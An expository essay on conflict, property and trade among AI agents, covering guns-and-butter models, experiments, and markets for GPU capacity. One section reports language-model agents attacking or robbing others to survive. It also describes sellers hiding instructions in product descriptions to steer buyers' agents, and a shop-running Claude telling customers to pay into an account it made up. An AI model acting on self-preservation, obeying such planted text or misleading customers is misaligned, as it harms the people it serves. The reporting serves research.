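The standard model of this choice comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, and others have since extended it. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, presents it as a choice between guns and butter for two countries with no higher authority to enforce their contracts. Side 1 has resources R1 and spends f1 of them on fighting, side 2 has R2 and spends f2, and both use the rest for production. Their joint output is

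Y = (R1 − f1) + (R2 − f2),

and side 1 gets the share

s = f1^m / (f1^m + f2^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. If one agent spends twice as many hours renaming files as the other, it gets 67 per cent of the output when m is 1, 80 per cent when m is 2 and 94 per cent when m is 4.

Side 1 wants to maximize its income, sY. More fighting raises its share, s, at the rate ms(1 − s)/f1 and lowers output, Y, one for one. Side 1 should add effort until the marginal gain in income, ms(1 − s)Y/f1, equals the marginal loss, s. This gives f1 = m(1 − s)Y, and the same reasoning for side 2 gives f2 = msY.

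If both sides have the same resources R, they fight equally hard and each gets half of the output. Then s is ½ and Y is 2(R − f), so f = m(R − f), or

f = mR / (1 + m).

When m is 1, each agent spends half of its resources on fighting. In the example, each earns 50 instead of the 100 it would earn if neither touched the other's files. When m is 2, each agent spends two-thirds of its resources on fighting and earns 33.

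Both agents would gain from a truce, but neither can rely on the other to keep it. Suppose m is 1 and they agree to spend only 10 hours each on fighting, which would give each an income of 90. If the studio's agent keeps to the deal, the bank's agent can raise its own income to about 121 by fighting for 35 hours instead, which leaves the studio's agent with about 34.

### The paradox of power

If both sides have enough resources, each devotes m(R1 + R2)/(2(1 + m)) to fighting, and they split the output equally even if one started with more. This is because dividing the condition for f1 by the condition for f2 gives f1/f2 = (1 − s)/s = (f2/f1)^m, which holds only if f1 = f2.

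Suppose the bank's agent has 120 hours, the studio's agent has 80, and m is 1. Both spend 50 hours on fighting. The bank's agent produces 70 units and the studio's agent produces 30, but they split the 100 units equally. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side devotes a larger share of its resources to fighting because most of what it can win is the other side's output.

The equal split fails when the poorer agent has too few resources to match the richer agent's effort. The table shows this for resources of 160 and 40, where the poorer agent puts everything it has into fighting.

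| Resources | m | Spent on fighting | Output left | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 100 and 100 | 2 | 67 and 67 | 67 | 33 and 33 |
| 120 and 80 | 1 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 160 and 40 | 1 | 49 and 40 | 111 | 61 and 49 |
| 160 and 40 | 4 | 61 and 40 | 99 | 84 and 15 |

The richer agent starts with four times as much as the poorer one. When m is 1, it ends up with only about a quarter more, but when m is 4, its income is more than five times the poorer agent's. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) likewise conclude in *The Paradox of Power* that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. Skaperdas adds that greater resources usually bring more power if the sides dislike risk or produce different goods that are worth more in combination.

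A more productive agent can end up with the smaller share, because it gives up more output for each hour it spends fighting and so fights less. Suppose each agent has 100 hours, m is 1, and a software upgrade lets the bank's agent transcribe four times as fast. The bank's agent now spends 42 hours fighting, while the studio's agent spends 83. Total output rises from 100 to 250, but the bank's agent gets only 83 and the studio's agent gets 167. Skaperdas cites work by Gonzalez in which a better technology can leave its adopter worse off than before, so nobody adopts it even when it is free.

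### When anarchy gives way to dominance

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, argues that anarchy is a form of order, since each side settles on a balance between production and fighting. It lasts only if the returns to fighting diminish strongly enough (m is low enough) and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise it may turn into a hierarchy or into a formless state he calls amorphy.

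The table can illustrate both conditions. If an agent needs an income of 20 to keep running, the poorer agent survives when m is 1 but not when m is 4, which leaves the richer agent with the folder to itself. If each agent needs 40, even two equally rich agents cannot both keep running when m is 2.

Fighting between software agents could be very decisive. An agent that gets the folder's administrator password can rename every file and lock the other agent out, which corresponds to a very high m. Dominance by one agent would then be more likely than a lasting stand-off. Separate folders with separate passwords would make a single break-in less decisive.

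The two sides may also settle without a fight. Suppose each agent has spent 50 hours preparing to fight over 100 units, and a fight would destroy a fifth of them. Fighting is worth 40 units to each agent on average, while an even split gives each 50. Skaperdas points out that the settlement still depends on how well each side has armed itself. Settling avoids the damage, but the agents have already lost the 100 hours they spent preparing. They may also fail to settle if they disagree about which of them would win.

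### Experiments with people

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 participants. People played in pairs, either once or repeatedly, and divided their resources between production, which set the pair's total income, and appropriation, which set how they shared it. They produced less when the rules made appropriation more effective. Under some rules, their incomes were also more equal than their starting resources, as the paradox of power predicts.

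Other experiments suggest that people can learn to stop fighting. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that participants put much less effort into taking from others when they met repeatedly. Some groups gave up fighting, though often only after fighting a lot. In *The Costs of Conflict*, cooperation rose by nearly a third when heavier arming made conflict more destructive. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, found that most participants invested too much in preparing for conflict, but that many then compromised even when fighting would have paid better. AI agents could find it harder to learn restraint from repeated meetings if they can return under a new name each time.

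### Predators, producers and a government

In a related model by Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim, everybody chooses to be either a producer or a predator. Producers divide their time between production and defence, while predators only take. The share of output that producers keep is

1 / (1 + θP/D),

where P is the number of predators per producer, D is the time spent on defence for each hour of production, and θ measures how effective predators are.

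*Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) tested a version of this model with students in Pittsburgh. In three sessions, ten students chose to be producers or predators in each of 30 rounds, with θ set at 3.4. The instructions used neutral labels such as "Type A" instead of "predator". In the predicted equilibrium, seven of the ten are predators and the three producers spend 70 per cent of their time on defence. The group produces only 9 per cent of what it could, and the producers keep less than a quarter of that.

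The students came fairly close to this prediction. In the last ten rounds, producers spent an average of 56 per cent of their time on defence, and on average slightly more than seven of the ten students in a session were predators. One session went worse, with producers spending only 29 per cent of their time on defence by the end. In two of its 30 rounds, all ten students chose to be predators, so there was nothing to take. Across the sessions, 17 of the 30 students were still switching between the roles in the last ten rounds.

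In three further sessions, an eleventh student acted as a government and set the level of defence for all producers. In the model, 80 per cent is just enough to make production the better choice for everybody. The student governments discovered this after about ten rounds on average, and the last ten rounds had an average of only 0.57 predators. Each participant could then earn $1.20 a round, compared with $0.60 for predators and $0.41 for producers in the equilibrium without a government. When a government lowered defence from 80 to 70 per cent, between four and eight students became predators.

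Even with a government, the group spent four-fifths of its time on defence. A cloud provider could do better in the transcription example, because locking each file to the agent that created it takes almost no computing time. The experiment also made government unusually trustworthy, because the student in charge earned the same as a producer and could not take more. A provider's income, by contrast, may depend on how many GPU hours its customers buy, including the hours they waste on fighting.

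### Language models that can rob or attack

Language-model agents may not respond to these incentives as students do. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed such agents on a grid where they used up energy at every step, gained more by moving onto food, and died if they ran out. The prompt explained these rules and listed the available actions, which included sharing energy with other agents and killing them to take theirs, but it gave the agents no goal.

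In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that killed the other could live longer, but it would still run out of energy eventually. Masumori and Ikegami ran the test with the standard prompt and again with one extra sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

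| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, standard prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

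(The study's text describes the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash the other way round. The figures here follow its results table.)

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in a "game" because its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. A simpler explanation is that the extra sentence changed the kind of story the model was continuing. The samples are also tiny. The percentages and standard deviations fit six trials per prompt, which would mean GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about 8 per cent of the time. Preliminary tests with milder wording than "attack and kill" produced similar behaviour.

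The study also concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test. The agents had nothing to produce, so the test didn't offer a choice between producing and taking. In longer runs with up to 60 agents and food that grew back, GPT-4o often shared and only occasionally attacked.

Later simulations gave agents more ways to make a living. *Artificial Leviathan* (2024) had made all of its agents selfish to study how social order emerges. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, instead mixed four types in a simulated band of hunter-gatherers. Each run started with eight agents, two of each type, all using GPT-5 mini. The prompts told "universal" agents to care about everyone and never to rob or fight, "reciprocal" agents to help those who help others, "kin-focused" agents to care only about their family, and selfish agents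 to care only about their own survival and number of offspring. Agents could gather plants, hunt together, share, fight or rob.

Only the selfish agents robbed anyone, partly because their prompt said they were willing to steal. But permission to steal was not enough to produce theft. The kin-focused agents' prompt also allowed them to rob and kill outsiders for their family's benefit, and although some of them killed, they never robbed anyone.

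Selfish agents or their descendants survived to the end in 4 of the 20 runs, compared with 12 for universal agents, 10 for reciprocal agents and 8 for kin-focused ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival. But the rules also made robbery less rewarding than gathering plants. With the published settings, a robber loses 1 health point on each attempt and takes 3 if it succeeds. Between equally strong agents, robbery succeeds 60 per cent of the time, for an average gain of 0.8. An agent that gathers plants can gain 9 points at no risk. If robbery had yielded more, selfish agents might have survived more often.

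Other agents also punished the selfish ones, sometimes before the selfish agents had robbed anyone. In one run with scarce food, where agents could see one another's types, a reciprocal agent proposed at the first step that the others eliminate both selfish agents. One of the selfish agents also kept attacking the other as a competitor, and both were dead by step 15. When Zhou and colleagues hid the types, the others had to judge by conduct, and selfish families lasted about 30 steps longer before dying out. AI agents that protected their property by punishing others for their labeled type could punish an agent whose label was wrong.

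Zhou and colleagues repeated the basic version, in which food was plentiful, with two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Kin-focused agents were again the most successful type. Rewording the prompts barely changed how well another model could recognise each agent's type from its behaviour, but that test doesn't show whether rewording changed how often agents robbed.

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined theft when food is very unequally divided. A language model controlled a robot that shared an isolated town with its owner and another simulated person. The robot had no food, its owner had 10 units and the other person had 100. Each model wrote ten plans for the robot's first day. An automated check counted 17 instances of stealing in DeepSeek-R1's plans, 2 in o4-mini's and none in DeepSeek-V3's. In separate runs where everyone started with 15 units, the check found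 no stealing by any of the five models tested.

The prompt pushed the robot towards theft, as did the inequality. The version that Chen and colleagues published states that avoiding death is the robot's top priority and that it is able to rob or steal. Adding an instruction to behave ethically removed every violation from the plans. That is encouraging for principals who want honest agents, but a principal who profits from theft has no reason to add the instruction.

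## Exchange: from keeping a resource to trading it

An agent that never steals can still cheat in a trade. Suppose the studio's agent holds a GPU slot that is worth 40 to it and 80 to the bank's agent, and they agree on a price of 60. Each would gain 20. But if the studio's agent releases the slot first, the bank's agent can use it without paying, and if the bank's agent pays first, the studio's agent can keep both the slot and the 60.

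The bourgeois convention doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Once the bank's agent is using the chip, it is the holder, so the studio's agent should give way even if it never receives what it was promised in return. To trade safely, the agents need either a way to hand over both goods at once or some assurance that the second handover will follow the first.

### Yee's model of ownership and trade

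Yee (2003), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, sets this problem aside and asks whether agents that trade do better than agents that only respect holders. The model adds a "trader" to the hawk–dove game. A trader follows the bourgeois convention unless it meets another trader and the newcomer values the resource more than the holder does. In that case, the holder sells the resource at a price between the two valuations.

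Suppose the slot is worth 80 to one agent and 40 to the other in every contest, so the average is still 60. The loser of a fight still loses 100, and which agent holds the slot is random. The table compares what an agent earns in each role.

| Role | Respecting holders, no trade | Trading at a price of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder, values the slot at 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Holder, values the slot at 40 | 40 | 60 |
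| Newcomer, values the slot at 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Newcomer, values the slot at 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 40 |

In a population of traders, an agent that respects holders but never trades would average 30, and a lone hawk or dove would average even less, so none of them can spread. But traders can spread among agents that only respect holders, because a lone trader earns the same 30 as everyone else and two traders that meet average 40. The price affects who gains from a particular sale, but an agent that sells as often as it buys averages 40 at any price between the two valuations.

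Trade also makes respect for holders more robust. If the loser of a fight lost only 40, a hawk among non-trading agents would average 35, more than their 30, and respect for holders would break down. Traders would still earn 40. With these valuations, trade is stable as long as the loser of a fight loses more than 20. (The formula in Yee's article gives a limit of about 47, but this does not follow from the article's payoff table.) Fighting is also stable until the loss reaches 60, so between 20 and 60 whichever behaviour becomes common first tends to persist. Yee suggests that added legal penalties for fighting could move people to trade instead.

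Animals rarely trade, which is puzzling if trade is so advantageous. Yee's explanation is that a price requires money or some record of who owes what. Cleaner fish exchange a service for food when they eat debris off larger fish, but both sides benefit immediately, so neither has to track a debt. AI agents can easily keep accounts, so this obstacle need not stop them. The model still assumes that every agreed sale goes through, since a trader cannot take the slot and withhold payment.

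### Barter with automatic swaps

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents could learn to trade without a built-in concept of an offer. In their game, Fruit Market, half of the agents were apple farmers, who picked apples easily but got eight times as much reward from eating a banana as from eating an apple. Banana farmers had the opposite skills and tastes.

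Each agent could advertise one of 18 offers, such as two apples for one banana. When two nearby agents had compatible offers, the game swapped their fruit in a single step, so neither could take the other's fruit without giving its own.

The agents soon specialised and began to trade. When apple and banana trees were equally common, the agents settled on about one banana per apple. When apple trees were twice as common, apples became cheaper. The rules did not set these prices, since any offer on the list would have left both sides better off than eating the fruit they grew best. On maps where the two fruits grew in different regions, some agents became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive.

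Trade did not develop when Johanson and colleagues replaced the offers with simpler actions that let an agent drop fruit or give it to a neighbour. The agents tried these actions briefly and then stopped using them. An agent that had just dropped an apple could pick it up and eat it for an immediate reward, and an agent that received a gift did not have to return the favour.

Two other features of the game supported trade. Agents lost reward if they went too long without eating, which encouraged them to carry spare fruit. Without this hunger penalty, they ate their fruit at once or slowly grew the kind they preferred, so they had little to offer and almost never traded. The game also normally let a generous offer match a more demanding one. When two offers had to mirror each other exactly, trade almost disappeared in 4 of 14 conditions, and prices no longer followed supply reliably.

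### Swapping food around a campfire

In an experiment published a year later, agents did learn to trade by dropping goods (Garbus and Pollack, 2023, *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Four agents gathered food on a small map with fruit on one side and greens on the other. Eating both at once earned ten times as much reward as eating only one. At night, agents in the dark lost far more reward than they could gain from food, so they gathered around a campfire, where they had little to do.

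For about 45,000 rounds of training, the agents sat by the fire and ate what they had collected. Then they began to trade in pairs. Two agents stood a square apart, each dropped half a unit of food, and they swapped places to collect each other's food. The gap gave each agent time to take back its own food if the other tried to cheat. When Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent and tried to cheat its partner, the partner always took its food back.

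Trading half a unit at a time also limits what a cheat can gain. If the bank's agent bought its GPU hour minute by minute, at 1 per minute, neither agent could lose more than about 1 to a cheat. This would suit jobs that can stop and resume, but not jobs that need the whole hour to be useful.

The swap offered less protection against outsiders. Garbus and Pollack had other agents try to steal food during exchanges, and the thieves succeeded at least once against seven of the eight pairs. In one of the five main trials, an agent learned to leave some greens for a potential intruder, which collected them while the first agent traded with a third. When Garbus and Pollack stopped the first agent from leaving greens, the intruder got in the way of the trade. They compare this to tolerated theft, in which those with plenty let others take some because defending it would take more effort than it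 is worth.

In Fruit Market, the handover was built in and the agents had to find a price. Agents in the campfire game met the same few partners regularly but had to work out the handover themselves. They managed that, but their price barely responded to supply, staying at roughly one for one even when the map had six units of one food for every four of the other. Some also traded little or nothing when their usual partner was absent, which would be a serious weakness on a cloud platform full of strangers.

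Garbus and Pollack attribute the trading to the long nights together. When they reduced the penalty for darkness, the agents traded less, and when they removed it, the agents rarely returned a gift. But a weaker penalty also let agents stay out and gather both foods themselves, so the experiment can't separate the effect of spending time together from the effect of needing to trade.

### People who could steal

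People can develop trade and a rule against theft at the same time, but they don't always succeed. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, studied this in a laboratory economy where theft cost the thief nothing. According to Wilson's *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* (2015), each of the eight participants had a field that produced red and blue items and a house where items turned into cash at the end of each period. Working alone, a participant could earn 26 or 30 cents a period. Two who specialised and traded could earn 80 and 90 cents.

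The instructions did not mention that participants could move items into other people's houses or take items out, so they had to discover this themselves. They could discuss it in a chat room. Property emerged in groups whose members understood the gains from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would benefit from not stealing, and then kept their word. Kimbrough and colleagues also gave some groups optional ways to protect their goods, but these tended to make outcomes worse. One possible reason, from the guns-and-butter model, is that effort spent on protection produces nothing.

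Wilson examined the chat from this experiment and three related ones. Participants used words for stealing about 50 times as often as those words occur in a large collection of American English, although the instructions described the moves neutrally. One participant who kept taking from others dismissed their complaints because it was "just a game", while another pointed out that the money was real. These people already had ideas about theft when they arrived, unlike the agents in Fruit Market and around the campfire.

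In *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2010), five of six groups turned taking into a form of trade. They developed a convention of "mutual taking", which let exchange crowd out theft. Kimbrough had tried to predict their behaviour with simulated agents that used reciprocity and trial and error. The prediction failed because the participants invented this convention and the agents did not have it. Once Kimbrough made it available to the agents, they adopted it and behaved like the participants.

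*Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar change. Many participants began by trying to take resources, and owners could resist at a cost to both sides. Over time, participants shifted to giving and returning gifts, although the instructions had not suggested it.

In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson gave participants in three simulated villages different histories. Those who had experienced unenforced property rights later found it harder to develop long-distance trade. If the same is true of agents, a platform that adds protection only after a period of theft may end up with less trade than one that had protection from the start.

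### Agents that buy and sell

Researchers can test how well language-model agents trade without first teaching them what buying and selling are. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. In its larger version, 100 agents shop on behalf of customers and 300 represent businesses such as restaurants. A seller sends a numbered proposal listing items and prices, and the buyer accepts and pays by citing its number. Central software handles the payment, so both sides are bound to the same terms.

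The simulation secures payment but does not model failed delivery, so a restaurant cannot take the money and then fail to cook the meal. Bansal and colleagues designed the software so that researchers could add refunds and reviews later.

Secure payment did not guarantee a good purchase. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Some sellers also hid false instructions in their descriptions, telling customers' agents to choose them. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to these sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Newer models may do better on both tests, but agents that bargain poorly may still get worse deals.

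Trading physical goods also requires someone to move them. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. It chose stock and set prices, while people restocked the shelves. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. No software tied payment to the goods, so the shop relied on honest customers and human staff to keep going.

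Agent payment protocols secure parts of this process. Google developed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. Under AP2, the user signs a mandate, which helps if an agent overspends or a buyer later denies placing an order but doesn't prove that the goods arrived. A buyer who paid by card may still be able to dispute the charge with the card issuer.

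Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced x402 in 2025 so that agents could pay for data and online services as they request them. The name comes from 402, a long-unused web status code meaning "Payment Required". When an agent requests a file, the server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and the server checks the payment and sends the file. The signature fixes the amount and the recipient, but a dishonest seller could send a useless file, and the basic protocol has no automatic refund. Small payments limit the loss, as with the half-units of food at the campfire.

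An escrow service can reduce this risk by holding the buyer's money until the goods arrive. A cloud provider controls both its GPU reservations and its customers' accounts, so it could reduce the risk further by transferring a GPU slot and the payment in one step, as Fruit Market did with apples and bananas. The same mechanism could settle auctions for computing capacity. A research report or software is harder to trade safely, because someone has to judge whether the seller delivered what the buyer ordered.

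## Markets and budgets for computing capacity

A GPU slot is easy to transfer, so agents could buy the computing time they need if someone gave them a budget and there were a rule for setting prices. Computer scientists have tried versions of this since the 1960s, first with people bidding and later with programs.

### From human bidders to programs that bid

In 1968, Ivan Sutherland, a pioneer of computer graphics, described an early auction for computer time at Harvard University. The university's PDP-1 computer served one user at a time, and people bid in advance for blocks of time on it. They bid in a made-up currency called yen, with more going to more important projects. Users got their yen back after using a block, so nobody ran out permanently. Sutherland reported that the auction avoided the swings in computer use that often came with monthly time accounts. Waldspurger, Hogg and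 colleagues call it a manual "futures market" in *Spawn* (1992) and count it among the forerunners of computational markets.

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler extended the idea to software in 1988. In *Markets and Computation*, they proposed "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. The owners of processors and storage would charge programs for using them. Each program would pass its charges on to the program or person it served, and might add its own fee, so the end user would pay for everything.

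Miller and Drexler argued that computer science had reinvented property rights by preventing one part of a large program from altering another part's data. They wanted to extend the same protection to processor time and storage. They also noted that a legal system can only penalise violations, whereas a computer system can make them impossible. They did not expect programs to trade everything, because accounting and negotiation would use up the gains from very small transactions. Instead, they expected small programs to group into "firms" that planned centrally.

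Miller and Drexler's *Incentive Engineering* describes an auction for slices of processor time. A program needs the processor to do anything, including raise its bid, so a program that bid too little could wait forever. The auction therefore raises bids automatically. Suppose a bank's job entered twenty minutes ago with a bid of 0 that rises by 2 a minute. Its bid is now 40, and the only other bid is 30, from a studio's new job. The bank wins and pays 30, because the winner pays the second-highest bid. If every job's bid starts at 0 and rises at the same rate, the job that has waited longest always runs next. Programs would rent storage, and the system would delete data that nobody paid to keep.

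Few measurements existed to test these proposals. Waldspurger and colleagues supplied some by building Spawn, a working market at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that sold time on idle office workstations. Administrators set each user's income, and some users could earn more by selling time on their own machines. A user's program divided its income among the smaller tasks it started. Tasks could not create money by copying themselves, which removed the incentive to copy that arises when every agent gets an equal share.

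The program that won an auction had a machine to itself for a short period, 60 seconds in most of the tests on real machines. It then had priority over other bidders to keep the machine, as long as it paid the going price. A program that could not pay lost the machine and could not resume its work elsewhere. If nobody else bid, the time was free.

Spawn, running on up to nine machines, did about 90 per cent of the work that the same machines could have done without it. In a simulation of 64 machines, three programs with incomes in the ratio 3:2:1 received machine time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. In a test on six machines, a new program doubled the total income in the market, and the average price doubled within a few rounds. These results assume honest participants, because Spawn had no protection against forged money.

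Prices were less steady in a single repeated auction that Waldspurger and colleagues examined. Three bidders received $1, $2 and $3 per round and raised their bids until they won. The price averaged $6, the sum of their incomes, but swung between $3 and $8. Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that it would be simpler to skip the auction and divide the machine in proportion to the bidders' incomes.

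### Sharing a pool and auctioning a slot

Computer scientists call this rule proportional sharing. Suppose a hospital joins the bank and the studio as a customer, and the three customers' agents bid for a pool of 100 GPU-hours. Each agent pays its bid and receives

hours = 100 × (its bid) / (sum of all bids).

The provider could instead sell a single GPU slot in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The table applies both rules to the same bids.

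| Customer | Bid | Proportional sharing of 100 GPU-hours | Second-price auction of one slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 30 | Gets 30 hours, pays 30 | Gets nothing, pays nothing |
| Studio | 20 | Gets 20 hours, pays 20 | Gets nothing, pays nothing |
| Hospital | 50 | Gets 50 hours, pays 50 | Gets the slot, pays 30 |

In the second-price auction, an agent does best to bid what the slot is worth to its principal. Suppose the slot is worth 50 to the hospital. Bidding 60 instead would change the result only if the highest competing bid were between 50 and 60, and the hospital would then pay more than the slot is worth. Bidding 25 would lose the slot to the bank and give up a gain of 20. This reasoning covers a single auction, and an agent with a fixed budget and many auctions ahead may bid less than a slot is worth because it may need the money later.

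In proportional sharing, a large bidder has a reason to hold down its bid even in a single round. If the hospital raised its bid from 50 to 75, it would get 60 hours instead of 50. The price would rise from 1 to 1.25 per hour, but the 10 extra hours would cost the hospital 2.5 each, because it would also pay more for the first 50 hours.

*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) shows that proportional sharing would produce the highest possible total value if users ignored their own effect on the price. If they take that effect into account, the Nash equilibrium still produces at least 75 per cent of that value.

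In the worst case, one agent values each hour at 2 and a very large number of other agents value it at about 1. Giving all 100 hours to the first agent would produce a value of 200. In equilibrium, the price is about 1 per hour, and the first agent buys only 50 hours, worth 100 to it. The others share the remaining 50 hours, worth about 50 to them, so the total is about 150.

The guarantee requires at least two users. For each user, an extra hour must always be worth something, but never more than the hour before it. Value must change smoothly with the number of hours, and having no hours must not count as a negative value. Each user must also be trying to maximize the value of its hours minus what it pays. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved the same 75 per cent bound, under similar conditions, for users who bid separately for several resources that they need together.

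Agents could easily fail to meet these conditions. A training run that needs 60 hours of computing time may be worth nothing if it gets only 50. An agent whose budget expires at the end of the month has no reason to leave any of it unspent, so it isn't weighing hours against money.

### Google's market for quotas

Spawn sold machine time by the minute. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes a market for longer-lasting rights that Google tried around 2009. Google gave its engineering teams budget dollars to buy quotas for long-term use of processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters of machines. Teams could also sell quotas to one another or back to the company.

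A team could bid for a whole bundle, such as processors and memory, accept it in any of several clusters, and state the most it would pay. Software then ran a clock auction, in which prices start low and rise wherever demand exceeds supply. At each step, the software found the cheapest acceptable bundle for each team and dropped the team if that bundle cost more than its limit. The auction ended when no resource was oversubscribed, and every winner paid the same price per unit.

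Google set higher starting prices in crowded clusters. Under one of its formulas, a resource that scored 90 out of 100 for utilization started at 2.2 times its normal cost, while one that scored 20 started at 0.55 times.

Google ran six auctions over several months in which its teams traded computing quotas. Stokely and colleagues analyzed the completed trades in one auction and found that most bids were for underused clusters, while most offers to sell came from crowded ones. Some large teams sold their quotas where prices were highest and moved. Others paid far more to stay than they would have paid elsewhere, because moving meant re-engineering their software. An administrator assigning teams to clusters would have had to find out how difficult each move was, but in the auction the teams judged this for themselves.

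Stokely and colleagues report better overall utilization but do not give a figure, and Google did not run a comparison group under the old system of fixed prices and manual quotas. In three of the auctions, 59, 88 and 50 per cent of trades went through. Some teams learned to profit from price differences between auctions, and Google redesigned its budgeting partly to discourage hoarding.

### Why quotas and fair shares remain common

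Nearly forty years after Sutherland's auction, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005), in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, asked why such markets had not caught on. They were optimistic about the theory and thought the main obstacles were practical.

A job needs both memory and a processor, but an agent that bids for each separately may win only one. Auctions that accept bids for whole bundles avoid this problem but are harder to design and compute. Dominant resource fairness, a rule that Ali Ghodsi and others introduced in 2011, allocates bundles without prices. Suppose the pool has 120 processor cores and 480 gigabytes of memory. Each of the bank's jobs needs 1 core and 8 gigabytes, and each of the studio's needs 4 cores and 4 gigabytes. The bank's jobs therefore use a larger fraction of the pool's memory than of its cores, while the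 studio's use a larger fraction of its cores. The rule gives each customer the same share of the resource it uses most heavily, so the bank's share of the memory equals the studio's share of the cores.

Here that share is two-thirds. The bank can run 40 jobs, using two-thirds of the memory, and the studio can run 20, using two-thirds of the cores. With half of the cores and half of the memory each, the bank could have run only 30 jobs and the studio 15. Ghodsi and colleagues also proved that customers cannot gain by misstating what their jobs need. But the rule does not account for urgency, so the bank's fraud-detection test counts the same as a job that could wait until tomorrow.

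**The effort of bidding.** Many markets sell capacity minutes or days before anyone uses it. A bidder that asks for too little may not finish its job, and one that asks for too much is more likely to lose to a rival that asks for less. Bidders also have to value their requests, and Shneidman and colleagues ask what four hours of processor time are worth to a researcher a week before a major deadline. An AI agent could handle the tedious part of bidding and might forecast its needs better than a busy person, but it would still need to know how much its principal values meeting the deadline.

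**Unstable prices and currencies.** Price swings like those in the repeated auction make it hard to plan a job that runs for days. Amazon began selling spare cloud capacity through bidding in 2009 but switched in 2017 to prices that it adjusts gradually. Shneidman and colleagues say made-up currencies have further problems because heavy users run out, hoarders take money out of circulation, and newcomers with fresh credit cause inflation. They suggest using real money, though they acknowledge that researchers dislike losing a machine to someone who can pay more.

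Spawn's administrators and Google's managers still had to decide who was important, but they did so once, when they set the budgets, instead of for every job. Waldspurger and colleagues mention earlier simulations in which how jobs received their initial money had little effect on overall performance. Those simulations did not examine how individual jobs fared, which is what the bank and the studio would care about.

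When capacity is shared by rules without prices, users have little reason to limit their requests. Under proportional sharing, someone has to set each user's weight. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out that users will always ask for the highest weight if it is free, and that administrators who set the weights themselves make mistakes and spend a lot of time doing it. PlanetLab, a worldwide research network, used proportional sharing without payment, and *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes the result as a tragedy of the commons. The paper's researchers ran an auction-based scheduler for PlanetLab and another for a large sensor network, but noted that no such scheme had yet been widely deployed.

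Quotas suit a small group whose needs an administrator understands, or a pool of computing capacity that rarely fills up. A market is more useful when demand regularly exceeds supply and only the users know which of their jobs can wait or move.

### Equal budgets for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, proposes funding agents by giving each user the same amount of a special currency. Their agents would use it to bid for computing power, access to private datasets and priority slots. An agent could also earn currency by giving way to another. For example, if two users' agents want the same holiday accommodation, one could yield for a payment and spend it on a request its user cares about more.

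The proposal builds on an auction imagined by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division passes his "envy test" if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle, including any unspent money. Suppose each customer has 100 credits, a GPU-hour costs 2 and access to a dataset costs 40. A bank buys 50 hours, while a studio buys access to the dataset and 30 hours. Each could have bought the other's bundle, so neither has reason to envy the other.

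The test is harder to pass when the resource is a single slot. If the bank and the studio each bid all 100 credits for it, one must go without and will envy the other. After such a tie, a strict version of Google's clock auction would leave the slot unsold, which Stokely and colleagues consider wasteful.

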